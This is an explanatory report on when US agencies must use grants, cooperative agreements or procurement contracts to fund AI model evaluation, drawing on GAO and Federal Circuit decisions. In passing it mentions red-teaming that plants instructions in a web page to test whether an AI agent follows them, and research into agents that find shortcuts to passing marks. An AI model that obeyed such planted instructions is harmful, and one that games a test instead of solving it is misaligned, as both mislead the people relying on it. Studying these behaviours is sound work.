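# Grant, cooperative agreement or procurement contract: the legal choice when governments fund AI model evaluation

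## What a government pays for when it funds AI model testing

Governments test some AI models with their own staff, and they pay companies, universities and nonprofits to help. Each payment needs a legal form. In the United States, an agency that buys testing for its own use signs a procurement contract. An agency that supports testing for the public's benefit makes a grant, or enters a cooperative agreement if its own staff will take a large part in the work. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 (the 1977 Act) governs the choice. The United Kingdom and the European Union make similar distinctions in procurement, grant and subsidy law.

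An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how secure it is. The term covers both building the test and running it. A simple evaluation might consist of several hundred chemistry questions, scored by the number of correct answers. A harder one might give the model a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. The evaluator is the outside company, university or nonprofit that does this work.

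### Three public bodies that test models

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so older award notices and contractors' announcements use one of those names. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

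NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with AI developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center is small for such a wide range of work. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. On September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* showed six teams, none of them hiring. The center can hardly keep many virologists, chemists and network attackers on staff under these conditions, and its chemical-biological and cyber teams already work with outside evaluators on their methods.

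Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, and with drawing top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers. It therefore probably needs outsiders less than CAISI does, but the pay gap makes some specialists hard to hire, and its stated job includes working with the wider research community.

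The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can evaluate these models, request information from the companies that provide them and apply sanctions. UK AISI, by contrast, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

Enforcement makes work, and the Office went to the market for help with it. In the tender (a public invitation to bid) for European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* technical assistance, it sought outside contractors to support its monitoring of compliance, above all its assessment of risks across the EU. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value at €9,080,000, in six lots. Five of the lots each cover one family of risk:

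- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- offensive hacking
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

The Office keeps some of its testing in-house. EU Careers (2026) advertised for technology specialists to build evaluation tools and run evaluations.

### What outside evaluators supply

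Much of the work is writing test questions and tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of these with a scoring rule, and writing one on dangerous biology or chemistry requires people who know the laboratory work. Before its center was renamed, NIST sought contractors to help develop evaluations and benchmarks of models' chemical and biological capabilities. GovernmentContracts' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI* (2025) shows that NIST made basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for later orders, with more than one supplier.

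The same evaluator can work under both American and European rules. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that builds biological threat evaluations, received an award from the US center and then joined the consortium that won the first lot of the EU tender.

Evaluators also supply people to attack a model, which is called red-teaming. An expert might look for wording that gets past the model's refusals. Another might plant instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, will follow them.

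Governments also pay for the software that feeds tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the result. UK AISI wrote such tools for itself, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted them. The European Commission instead wanted its contractors to supply new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Secrecy is useful because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it.

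The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's internal parameters, but testers have to find computers to run it on. Such hosting is an ordinary commercial service. GovernmentContracts' *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) is a sources-sought notice, which a buyer uses to find out who could supply a service before deciding how to buy it.

An agency may instead want a finished report on one named model. The US center wrote one itself on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The AI Office will get some of its assessments from outside organizations. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI promises the Office assessments of frontier models (the most capable ones), benchmarks, and threat models, which describe how someone might use AI to cause a particular harm.

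Open research on measurement is very different from a report on one model. It covers questions such as whether a high benchmark score predicts good performance at real work, and whether an agent solved a task or found a shortcut to a passing mark. CAISSI's staff study such questions, and an agency can also pay a university to study them and publish the answers. Anyone who runs tests can then use the results, including the agency that paid. The research therefore benefits both the agency and the public, which causes much of the difficulty in choosing a legal instrument.

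### Contract, grant and cooperative agreement

Under a procurement contract, a government acquires goods or services for its own direct benefit or use. For example, an agency that needs a guidance manual for one of its programs might pay a firm to write one to the agency's specifications.

A grant transfers money, or something else of value, to a recipient to support a public purpose, and the agency takes little part in the work. For example, Congress authorized grants to the states for building sewage treatment works, up to a set percentage of the estimated cost, with the states paying the rest. Money was short, so many grants were below the maximum, and in 1961 the question arose whether the government could increase them in a later year.

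The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which gives opinions on the lawful use of federal money, allowed the increases. *Federal Assistance* (2006), a chapter of GAO's legal manual, describes the case. If the grants had been ordinary contracts, the government would have needed something extra in return for paying more. But the government only ever received the benefit to the public and the country of having the plants.

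A grant recipient must still spend the money on the authorized purpose and account for it. Courts treat accepting a grant as creating a kind of contract.

A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. The Senate report on the 1977 Act gave the early stages of welfare programs as a possible example, when federal staff might work alongside a state agency while the standards are still taking shape, then step back once the state can manage alone. Reading progress reports and checking accounts would not make an award a cooperative agreement, because an agency must do that for every grant.

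Lawyers group grants and cooperative agreements together as "assistance", and most of the legal trouble comes from the boundary between assistance and procurement. According to *Federal Assistance*, the question in GAO and court decisions is whether an award should have been a contract, which depends on the principal purpose of the relationship, whatever the parties call it. Those decisions rarely if ever depend on whether the award should have been a grant or a cooperative agreement.

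Agencies have other options, including prizes, other transactions and cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), each with its own rules. Other transactions are flexible agreements that are not grants, cooperative agreements or procurement contracts. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory cannot pay its partner.

### Why Congress passed the 1977 Act

For most of the twentieth century, no general statute told federal agencies when to use a grant and when to use a contract. In 1969 Congress set up the Commission on Government Procurement to study how agencies bought things. The Commission also looked at grants, because it could not tell where procurement ended. Its 1972 report described two opposite faults, which GAO's *Agencies Need Better Guidance For Choosing Among Contracts, Grants, And Cooperative Agreements* (1981) summarized. Some agencies used grants to avoid competition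 and other procurement requirements. Elsewhere, officials ran real grants like contracts, with controls they thought the federal interest required and heavy paperwork for recipients.

The Senate committee that handled the 1977 bill made the same two findings. Agencies' failure to distinguish the two relationships had led to grants being used to avoid the procurement rules and to "unnecessary red tape" in genuine grants. Federal aid to state and local governments was growing quickly, from $24 billion in 1970 to about $90 billion in fiscal year 1980.

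Both houses of Congress passed an earlier version of the law by voice vote in 1976, but President Gerald Ford vetoed it that October on the advice of his budget office. Drafts of the veto message, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *10/23/76 S1437 Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1976 (vetoed) (2)* (1976), praise the bill's goal but object that forcing thousands of transactions into three categories would reduce agencies' flexibility, and that basic research would be particularly hard to classify. They favor guidance from the budget office instead, which the government could revise as it learned.

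Congress tried again the next year, and U.S. Congress' *Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977* (1978) became law on February 3, 1978. Its stated purposes address both of the Commission's complaints. The current wording, in U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements*, aims to remove needless administrative requirements on recipients. It also aims to "maximize competition" in procurement but only to "encourage" it in grants and cooperative agreements, so an agency that mislabels a purchase as a grant escapes the stricter standard.

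Ford's objection had some merit. When GAO reviewed the Act in 1981, it found that some agencies were still using grants or cooperative agreements to obtain items such as their own program manuals. GAO blamed vague guidance from the budget office and half-hearted effort by the agencies, and did not ask Congress to abandon the three categories. But the warning about research applies fairly strongly to AI evaluation, where the same work can be both a scientific contribution and a tool that the paying agency badly wants.

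Suppose an official at a testing agency has funding to find out whether new models could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The official could hire a company to build a test and deliver it only to the agency. Or a university could use federal support to build a similar test and publish its methods for every laboratory to use, with or without the agency's own scientists working on the project. Each arrangement would produce a test, and the same people might even write the questions. Before committing any money, the official has to decide which arrangement the agency is entering and choose the legal instrument that fits it.

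## Deciding whether a US award buys a service or supports a public purpose

Under section 6303 of the 1977 Act, a US agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services, by purchase, lease or barter, for the "direct benefit or use of the United States Government". Under section 6304, it must use a grant when its principal purpose is to transfer "a thing of value" to a recipient for "a public purpose of support or stimulation" that a federal law authorizes. Section 6305 sets the same test for cooperative agreements, except that the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work.

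Sections 6304 and 6305 also require the agency to be making the transfer "instead of acquiring" something for the government's direct benefit or use. An agency therefore cannot turn a purchase into a grant by pointing out that the purchase also serves the public. It must decide which purpose is the main one and choose procurement or assistance accordingly.

### What the key phrases mean

An award can have several purposes, but under the "principal purpose" wording only the main one decides the instrument. In GAO's *B-227084.5* (1987), the question is whether the agency mainly wants to meet the federal government's immediate needs or to help an outside body serve a public purpose.

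That decision concerned a ship simulator that the Maritime Administration, part of the Transportation Department, owned at the US Merchant Marine Academy. Researchers used it to study ship handling and harbor design, and mariners trained on it. In 1986 the agency looked for a private operator and offered a five-year cooperative agreement. It described its aim as helping the operator develop a national resource for maritime research. The operator would charge its clients and could look for commercial customers. The original terms included no direct support, but the agency later told bidders that it could provide $1.7 million in seed money.

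Port authorities and shipping companies already used the simulator, but so did the Army Corps of Engineers, the Navy, the Panama Canal Commission and the Maritime Administration itself. GAO concluded that the company would run the simulator mainly for government agencies, so the award should have been a contract.

The Maritime Administration asked GAO to reconsider. It argued that the handover was a separate transaction, meant to end the government's competition with private research firms and save money on upkeep. It added that federal customers would have to buy any later services through the normal purchasing process. GAO ruled against the agency again in *B-227084.6* (1988). It accepted that an agency's choice of instrument deserves deference, but it judged the purpose from all the surrounding circumstances. The agency's case was weakened because it had since given the operator a contract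 without competition, on the grounds that the government needed the simulator to be available in a national emergency.

A service can be for the government's "direct benefit or use" even if government staff don't use it. GAO's *Comments on OPM Health Plan Customer Satisfaction Survey* (1994) cites two earlier cases. In one, the General Services Administration licensed companies to run pay phones in the federal buildings it controlled. In the other, a bankruptcy court let a firm sell photocopies of court papers to the public. GAO treated both arrangements as procurement because they met needs of the agency and the court, as well as serving visitors and the public.

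A "thing of value" can be property or services as well as money, according to the editors' notes in the U.S. Code, so free use of a government supercomputer could be a grant. The phrase does little to distinguish grants from purchases, since a contractor also receives something of value, and the distinction depends instead on why the government provides it.

### An exception that works in one direction

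Section 6303(2) lets an agency use a contract whenever it "decides in a specific instance" that one is appropriate. Sections 6304 and 6305 have no matching clause. An agency can therefore buy research under a contract even when a grant would also have been proper, but it cannot use a grant for something it is mainly buying.

The White House budget office can exempt a program or a single transaction from the Act, and Congress can do so by statute, but such exemptions are not routine. According to *Federal Assistance*, by the early 1980s the budget office had used its power only for nonmonetary grants and certain revenue-sharing programs.

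In a doubtful case, then, a contract is the safer choice under the Act, though it imposes procurement formalities on work that may not need them. For research, however, *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the government's purchasing regulation, requires agencies to use contracts "only when" the principal purpose is to acquire supplies or services for the government's direct benefit or use. Agencies should use grants or cooperative agreements to support research for another public purpose.

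That policy leaves out the discretion that section 6303(2) gives agencies. A regulation cannot repeal a statute, but contracting officers work from the regulation, so an agency that relies on section 6303(2) for a research project should expect to explain its choice.

### Who needs the result

The Act has no checklist for determining an award's principal purpose. GAO's decisions mostly depend on who needs the result, whose legal duty the work fulfills, who defines the work and what happens to the output.

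The decision closest to a project on AI evaluation methods concerns a study of pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pesticides by weighing their risks against their benefits, and in the mid-1980s it worried that the methods and data for estimating the benefits were weak. At EPA's request, the National Academy of Sciences proposed a study to develop better methods for both chemical and non-chemical pesticides. Another federal body, the Council on Environmental Quality, planned to fund the study and asked GAO whether it could use a cooperative agreement.

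GAO's answer, in GAO's *Council on Environmental Quality and Office of Environmental Quality* (1986), was that the Council needed a contract. The Academy's proposal promised to help "regulatory agencies and researchers" analyze the economic effects of new rules. GAO found that EPA and other regulators were clearly the main intended users. (The Council also had no statutory power to give assistance, so a cooperative agreement was impossible anyway.)

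Much of this would also apply to a study of how to test AI models. The Academy was going to produce general methods without judging any one product, and outside researchers could have used those methods too. The Council was paying for a study that EPA needed, but section 6303 refers to the benefit of the United States Government, so it doesn't matter if one agency pays and another uses the result.

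EPA itself made this mistake in 1989, when one of its regional offices used a cooperative agreement to have the University of Kansas manage a conference on environmental information. The award totaled $533,523, of which the university contributed about 5 percent. About 400 EPA employees attended, along with almost 300 people from outside the federal government, most of them from state agencies. EPA's inspector general later concluded that the university had provided support services directly to EPA, which should have bought them under a contract.

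GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Inspector General--Cooperative Agreement--Procurement* (1997) is weak authority on where the boundary lies, because EPA had already conceded the point. GAO mainly had to decide whether anyone should repay the travel costs of 171 outside guests, and it found that nobody had to. The record is more useful for showing how the mistake happened. The regional official wanted state and Native American officials to attend, knew that contract money could not pay for their travel, and chose a cooperative agreement for that reason. GAO noted that she apparently made the choice without reference to the 1977 Act. The Act required her to base the choice on what EPA was trying to get, rather than on which expenses each instrument allowed.

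### Whose duty the work performs

GAO's 1994 decision on the health plan survey is a harder case because the arrangement looked very little like a purchase. For years, the Center for the Study of Services, a nonprofit, had surveyed Washington-area members of the federal employees' health plans and published the results in its magazine. In early 1994 the Center asked the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the health program, for help with a national survey. The two signed a memorandum of understanding under which OPM paid nothing.

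The plans would pay instead, at $798 each for the basic service, or about $263,000 in total if all 330 had joined. The nonprofit could abandon the survey at any time, and it had to release the raw data to anyone who asked. OPM argued that it had merely helped with someone else's project, and that any benefit to itself was incidental.

GAO said it might have agreed if those had been the only facts. But OPM had written to the plans describing what their "obligations under the contract" would be, without suggesting that they could decline. The questionnaire had OPM's name and seal on it, and OPM's cover letters urged members to reply. GAO concluded that OPM had used significant influence over the survey to get information for its own work.

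GAO gave heavy weight to the law that set up the health program, which required OPM to study the program continually, including through surveys, and to give members the information they needed to choose a plan. OPM had told the plans that it would distribute the survey results to federal employees and retirees and consider those results in its own contracting. The survey therefore served duties that Congress had assigned to OPM, and GAO held that OPM should have used a contract.

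This reasoning could go too far, because every grant program carries out some task that Congress has given an agency. A grant cannot become a purchase merely because it helps the agency do its job. In a 1982 case about solar power, the Energy Department had a statutory responsibility to "conduct, support, and stimulate" solar research, so it could meet that responsibility by supporting other people's research. OPM, by contrast, had to carry out the studies and inform its members itself. GAO did not draw this contrast, but the difference probably explains both results better than a rule that any award connected with a statutory duty is a purchase.

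### Who defines the work and what happens to the output

In the solar case, the Energy Department wanted a prototype generator that combined a mirrored dish with a Stirling engine, which runs on outside heat. It published a detailed notice, received five proposals and planned to sign a cooperative agreement with Advanco. A losing bidder, Electronic Space Systems Corporation, complained to GAO that the department was using the agreement to avoid the competition rules for procurement.

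The company argued that the government would benefit directly because it could use such generators at remote military posts and weather stations. It also argued that the notice read like a procurement because it called for "proposals", named a single point of contact and used points to score the bids.

GAO rejected both in *Electronic Space Systems Corporation* (1982). Private firms could use the generators just as well, for example in oil exploration or logging. GAO also denied that benefit decides the question. It asked instead whether the government mainly wanted to acquire the goods or to stimulate their production. According to the notice, the department wanted to encourage firms to identify a market, then build and test a prototype that would help with early sales. It hoped for a commercial product in 1984 or 1985. GAO found that the specifications and the sample statement of work fitted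 that purpose.

The decision is a limited precedent. GAO dismissed the complaint on the company's own filings, before the Energy Department had answered, because the company had not clearly shown that the project should have been a procurement. GAO also said the Act gives agencies considerable discretion, and that GAO would step in only if an agency had ignored the statutory and regulatory guidance or lacked authority to give assistance. An agency should be careful about relying on the case if its own documents describe a product it needs.

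An agency's control over the work is fairly weak evidence that it is buying a service. GAO approved a cooperative agreement for a prototype that the Energy Department had specified in detail, and it found that the health survey was a procurement even though the idea came from the nonprofit. An agency's participation cannot by itself prove a purchase, since every cooperative agreement involves it. Control counts for more when the agency uses it to get a result for its own operations, as OPM did.

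An official can learn more by asking who will use the output. The solar prototype was meant to lead to a product that firms would sell. The pesticide methods were going to regulators, and OPM would use the survey to run its health program. Publication does not settle the question either. OPM's agreement put the survey tables in the public domain, and an agency could likewise publish a test that it needed and ordered.

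### Why public benefit does not turn a purchase into a grant

An agency that tests AI models could reply that paying for tests supports a public purpose, because the agency has no commercial interest in the results and the public needs to know what the models can do.

Nearly everything a government buys could be said to benefit the public. Accurate weather forecasts do, and the weather service still has to buy its instruments under procurement contracts. If public benefit were enough to justify a grant or cooperative agreement, section 6303 would apply to almost nothing. Congress avoided that result with the words "instead of acquiring", which exclude an award whose main purpose is to get something for the government's own use, however good the government's reasons for wanting it.

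OPM made a similar argument in the survey case, saying that the survey served the public by helping federal employees compare health plans. GAO replied that OPM's own statute already required the agency to accomplish essentially these purposes, so the survey served no independent public purpose.

According to *Federal Assistance*, a grant meets the recipient's own need. An official could therefore ask whether the project would still be worth doing if the agency no longer wanted the result. A university studying how to measure AI models would probably still want to finish and publish its research, but a company hired to test one model for the agency would have no reason to continue.

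This check can fail, though. In the survey case, the nonprofit wanted the data for its magazine whether or not OPM used them, but GAO still found that the award was a procurement. A recipient's own interest in the work does not keep an award from being a procurement if the agency takes over the project for its own purposes.

Funding work that informs the public can count as buying a service or as supporting a public purpose. *Federal Assistance* lists a 1983 decision that the Energy Department should have used a contract to fund college forums on nuclear energy. It also describes how the Bureau of Land Management helped pay for a brochure about Michigan's historic lighthouses under a cooperative agreement with other federal, state and nonprofit partners. In 2003 GAO decided that a law on government printing did not cover the brochure, because it benefited all the partners and was not work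 for the government. GAO did not cite the 1977 Act, but its reasoning was similar.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

GAO has admitted more than once that the distinction is hard to make. The word "principal" requires an agency to rank its purposes, but the Act has no method for doing so. GAO relied on the main users in the simulator case, the intended readers in the pesticide case, and the program's stated goal and authorizing law in the solar case. These kinds of evidence can support different conclusions about the same award.

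The problem is worst for research with two purposes. Suppose an agency wants to know whether high scores on a benchmark predict dangerous abilities in practice. The agency, along with many laboratories and universities, would use the answer in its own testing. If the agency asked for the study because it had to choose a test next year, the pesticide decision favors a contract. If it ran an open program to advance the science of measurement, and expected to use the findings only as everyone else would, the solar decision favors assistance. Many projects will have some of each, and careful lawyers could disagree about them.

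Expected future use is uncertain evidence too. The Maritime Administration predicted that private customers would eventually use the simulator much more. GAO gave this prediction little weight because there was no sign of when that would happen, and judged the award by the government's continuing use. The Energy Department, by contrast, could cite a product that it wanted on the market within a few years. An agency that justifies a grant by a test's future value to outsiders should be able to say who will use the test and roughly when.

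In the survey case, GAO observed that agencies can often control whether an arrangement is a procurement by how they structure it. This is legitimate if the substance changes, for instance if an agency lets a university choose its own research question and gives up any claim to a result by a set date. Rewriting the purpose clause while keeping the same delivery schedule and internal use would not change the substance.

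The courts have not made the test much clearer. The main appellate ruling, *CMS Contract Mgmt. Servs. v. United States* (2014, summarized by Justia), concerned intermediaries in federal housing aid. A more recent challenge concerned a cooperative agreement through which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) offered up to $190 million over five years to control HIV and tuberculosis in a South African province. BroadReach, a for-profit health company, argued that USAID was buying services and should have used a procurement contract.

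Before publishing the offer, USAID recorded its reasons for the choice. It would not require a particular approach or the delivery of specific services, the recipient would act as an independent body, and the work would support South Africa's own efforts against the two diseases. These reasons fit the Act's wording fairly well, but no judge ruled on them. USAID canceled the program in March 2025 during the new administration's review of foreign aid, and the U.S. Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case, *BroadReach Healthcare Pty Ltd v. United States* (2025), as moot. GAO had already rejected BroadReach's complaint, mainly because it was filed too late.

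The many recent lawsuits over canceled grants do not settle whether an award should have been a contract. Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation* explains that a major issue in them has been a separate question, namely which court can hear the claims.

An official with a mixed project may be able to divide the work. When a jointly financed project draws on more than one program or appropriation, section 6308 lets the agency use different kinds of relationship for parts that call for them. A university might then receive a grant for open research on measurement, while a separate contract pays for the tests the agency needs. If the parts cannot be separated, section 6303(2) makes a contract the safer choice, though the purchasing regulation's policy on research may be an obstacle.

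The official should record the reasons for choosing an instrument in the file, and agencies have sometimes been careless about this. EPA's own rules required staff to justify using a grant instead of a contract in a decision memorandum, and in 2004 GAO recommended that EPA improve its compliance. In a useful memorandum for a testing award, the official would state who needs the result, what the agency will do with it, and what the recipient is trying to accomplish for itself. If the official cannot say what the recipient is trying to accomplish for itself, the award is probably a purchase.

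## Classifying awards where the evaluator serves someone other than the agency

An agency that pays for AI testing is often not the main user of the results. NIST's AI testing center could pay a nonprofit to test a developer's model before release and give the developer the findings. It could also pay a university to teach another department's staff to run evaluations, or a company to publish test scores for anyone choosing a model. In each case, someone else receives the service, so the agency might conclude that it is buying nothing for its own "direct benefit or use" and can make a grant.

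An agency often needs a procurement contract even when the evaluator serves someone else. The evaluator may be an intermediary, which provides a service to another party on the agency's behalf. If the agency mainly wants the intermediary's services, it needs a contract, whoever receives them. In a 1981 report on a bill to amend the 1977 Act, a Senate committee wrote that the choice of instrument "depends solely on the principal federal purpose in the relationship with the intermediary". In the same passage, it called any benefit to another party "irrelevant". The Federal Circuit relied on that passage in the leading court decision, *CMS Contract Management Services v. Massachusetts Housing Finance Agency* (2014).

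The committee did accept a cooperative agreement with an intermediary where the government mainly wants to help the intermediary produce something that it then delivers to others. The Department of Justice stressed this part of the report in *United States of America v. CMS Contract Management Services*, its petition asking the Supreme Court to review the Federal Circuit's decision. It also pointed out that nothing in the Act's text makes a body's role as an intermediary decisive. A committee report is not law, but the rule follows fairly directly from the principal-purpose test, which concerns the agency's relationship with the party it pays.

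### The same service under a grant and under a contract

Two early GAO decisions reached different results on very similar work. In the first, *Burgos & Associates* (1979), GAO approved a grant from the Commerce Department's Office of Minority Business Enterprise to an organization that would advise minority-owned firms on management and technical matters.

In the second, GAO's *Civic Action Institute* (1982), the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave a nonprofit a cooperative agreement worth up to $281,476 to provide advice on using volunteers to communities that received federal development grants. A rival nonprofit complained, and GAO decided that HUD should have used a contract.

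Both agencies were paying an outside organization to advise someone else, but their legal authority differed. A 1971 executive order let the Commerce office assist public and private organizations that would help minority businesses. HUD's statute let it provide technical assistance to states, local governments and groups that those governments had designated, but no provision let HUD make grants to other organizations to deliver that assistance. GAO therefore concluded that HUD was acquiring the nonprofit's services.

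GAO did not explain the Commerce grant this way until 1982. It acknowledged that its earlier decisions had approved grants to intermediaries without discussing when such grants would be improper. One of those decisions, on desegregation advice for public schools, had involved a statute that did not specify the form of assistance. The complaining nonprofit had also sought a cooperative agreement itself. For these reasons, GAO left HUD's award in place and applied its ruling only to future awards.

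An agency with the power to help AI developers test their models may lack the power to support a nonprofit that would do the testing for them. Even if the law allows support for the nonprofit, the award may still be a procurement contract, because an agency can buy services from a body that it could also have assisted. HUD was in roughly this position when it clashed with GAO again thirty years later.

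### HUD hands over its housing contracts

HUD's Section 8 program subsidizes rent for low-income tenants in privately owned buildings. It generally pays the owner the difference between the rent and 30 percent of the tenant's adjusted income. By the mid-1990s, HUD itself administered about 20,000 of the contracts with owners, and state and local public housing agencies administered about 4,200 more using HUD's money.

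The contracts were starting to expire just as HUD was planning to cut its staff by a third. In 1997 Congress let HUD renew them and encouraged it to share the administrative work with capable state, local and other bodies. In its budget request for fiscal year 2000, HUD asked for an extra $209 million and wrote that it planned "to procure the services of contract administrators", which would free its staff for duties that only government can perform.

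In May 1999 HUD invited housing agencies to compete for the work in each state. The winners would check that owners provided decent and safe housing, pay the owners on time and send HUD the required documents. HUD said it would choose the proposals offering the best overall value to the Department. It also said the competition was not a formal procurement, though it would follow many procurement principles.

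HUD ran a second competition in 2011 and announced that the new awards would save more than $100 million a year. Losing bidders filed 66 protests with GAO over the awards in 42 states. They argued, among other things, that the awards were procurement contracts and that HUD had not followed procurement law. HUD withdrew the disputed awards and promised to revise its process, so GAO dismissed the protests as moot.

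In March 2012 HUD offered nearly identical work under a "notice of funding availability", a name agencies normally use for assistance, and for the first time expressly called the awards cooperative agreements. It also said it would consider an out-of-state agency only where no qualified in-state agency applied. This rule shut out bidders that HUD had judged the best value in states other than their own a year earlier. According to the Department of Justice, HUD adopted the rule partly because many state attorneys general had written that out-of-state agencies could not lawfully operate in their states. Several housing agencies protested again.

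### GAO's ruling and HUD's refusal

GAO upheld the new protests in *Assisted Housing Services Corporation* in August 2012. HUD argued that it was helping state and local bodies do their own job of providing affordable housing, and that no law required it to administer the contracts itself. GAO replied that HUD still had a legal obligation to pay the owners. HUD's own handbook also gave the department "primary responsibility" for administration, with portions of the work assigned to others.

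HUD had also told applicants that its own staff would administer the contracts in any state without a qualified bidder. This weakened HUD's case, because GAO treats an intermediary's work as a purchase if the agency would otherwise have to use its own staff to provide the service. GAO recommended that HUD cancel the notice and run a procurement.

In December 2012 HUD announced that it would go ahead anyway. In a letter to the head of GAO, it said it had never used procurement contracts for these awards in the program's 38 years, and that switching would require major changes to its relationship with the housing agencies. It also feared that open competition might conflict with the Housing Act, which required it to work with public housing agencies. Such refusals are very rare. The protesters counted ten between 1997 and 2012, when GAO upheld 1,099 protests.

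### Two courts disagree

The housing agencies sued, and in April 2013 the Court of Federal Claims ruled for HUD. HUD had conceded that if a statute required it to sign the contracts with owners itself, it would have a duty to administer them, and the awards would be procurement contracts. The judge found no such statute. Congress had told HUD to renew assistance for owners who asked, but HUD could provide that assistance through a housing agency. Some HUD regulations named HUD as the administrator, but the judge held that the renewal contracts, which named the housing agencies, took precedence.

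The judge also noted that HUD had limited the competition to public housing agencies. The limit seemed to make sense only if HUD regarded the agencies as its "governmental partners", since it could have hired anyone competent if it just wanted routine administration. In the judge's view, HUD could share responsibility with the states and save money without turning the program into a procurement.

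The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in March 2014. It focused less on what the Housing Act required than on why HUD had started the program and how HUD had described it. In its budget request, HUD had referred to procuring services, and it had explained elsewhere that "major staff downsizing" led it to look for new ways to conduct its business. It had also repeatedly described the housing agencies' work as support for its field staff. The court concluded that HUD mainly wanted help overseeing its own program.

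In a note to clients, the law firm Reed Smith identified three factors in the decision: the reason for the program, the agency's description of the work and the nature of the payments. Much of the evidence on the first two was more than ten years old. An agency that now tells Congress it needs outside AI testers because it cannot hire its own is creating the same kind of evidence, even if it later calls the award a grant.

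### Why neither payment was a "thing of value"

Assistance requires the transfer of a thing of value to the recipient, and HUD said it was transferring two. One was the rent subsidy, about $9 billion, which passed through the housing agencies to the owners. The other was the fee for administering the contracts, which HUD estimated at about $260 million in total.

The Federal Circuit held that the subsidy gave the housing agencies nothing of value. HUD already owed the money to the owners, and the housing agencies had no right to it or control over it. They had to return any excess and the interest.

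The government objected that money always has value. The Act referred to "money, property, services, or anything of value" until 1982, when Congress reworded it without meaning to change its substance. The government compared the subsidy to a gift of $1 million that a charity must spend on college scholarships. The charity has to pass the money on, but it has still received something that advances its mission. The government argued that the housing agencies likewise wanted more affordable housing in their areas.

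This comparison is somewhat persuasive, but HUD already owed the owners their subsidies and was using the housing agencies to pay that debt, whereas the donor in the example doesn't already owe the students their scholarships. An AI testing agency would be doing much the same as HUD if it gave a nonprofit $2 million to pass on to testers whom the agency had already agreed to pay.

The court's treatment of the fee is less convincing. It accepted that money can be a thing of value "in certain circumstances", but found that the fee appeared only to cover the housing agencies' operating expenses. But many ordinary grants cover only a project's costs, and the agreements let the housing agencies spend any surplus fees on other purposes. GAO gave a better explanation, accepting that the fee was a thing of value but finding that HUD paid it as compensation for a service, so the fee's principal purpose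 was not to assist the housing agencies.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2015, which left the Federal Circuit's decision in force.

### Farmers who feed migrating birds

Less than two years after the HUD ruling, the same court, the Federal Circuit, approved an arrangement that looked at least as much like a purchase. *Hymas v. United States* (2016) concerned the Umatilla and McNary wildlife refuges in the Pacific Northwest, where the Fish and Wildlife Service had let private farmers grow crops under cooperative agreements since the 1970s. No money changed hands. A farmer typically kept 75 percent of the crop and left the rest for migratory birds and other wildlife.

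Jay Hymas, a local farmer, tried to get one of these agreements in 2013 and 2014. The Service gave priority to farmers who had already worked refuge land successfully, and it turned him down. He sued, arguing that the Service should have held an open competition. The trial judge agreed, finding that the Service was obtaining farmers' services to feed the birds and that the farmers were intermediaries, like HUD's housing agencies.

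The appeals court disagreed by two votes to one. The majority found that two wildlife laws allowed the Service to make cooperative agreements with private farmers. It also found that the right to farm the land and keep most of the crop was a thing of value. The public purpose was wildlife conservation, and the Service took a substantial part in the work by advising on crops, farming methods, pesticides and harvests.

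The majority also held that the Service received no direct benefit, because the farmers paid it nothing and the wildlife ate the share left in the fields. The farming advanced the Service's mission, but the majority regarded this as an indirect benefit that nearly all cooperative agreements provide. The majority distinguished the HUD case on the grounds that the wildlife laws let the Service assist the farmers themselves, whereas HUD had used the housing agencies to serve others.

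Judge Kara Stoll dissented. In its plans, the Service had considered using refuge staff to grow the crops, paying farmers money to do it, or giving them a share of the harvest in exchange. Stoll saw no meaningful difference between the last two options. Section 6303 covers acquisition by "barter" as well as by purchase, and the plans stated that farmers could harvest and sell the remaining crops "in return" for producing the refuge's share. Stoll wrote that without the farmers, the Service would have done the work itself, just as HUD would have.

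Stoll's account of the exchange is more persuasive. The majority's point that the wildlife ate the crops is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's view that a benefit to someone else is irrelevant. HUD's tenants and landlords were also outsiders, and the benefit to them did not justify HUD's use of cooperative agreements. The Service's involvement in the farming doesn't explain the different result either, since HUD had also said it expected to be substantially involved.

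### What the two rulings leave unsettled

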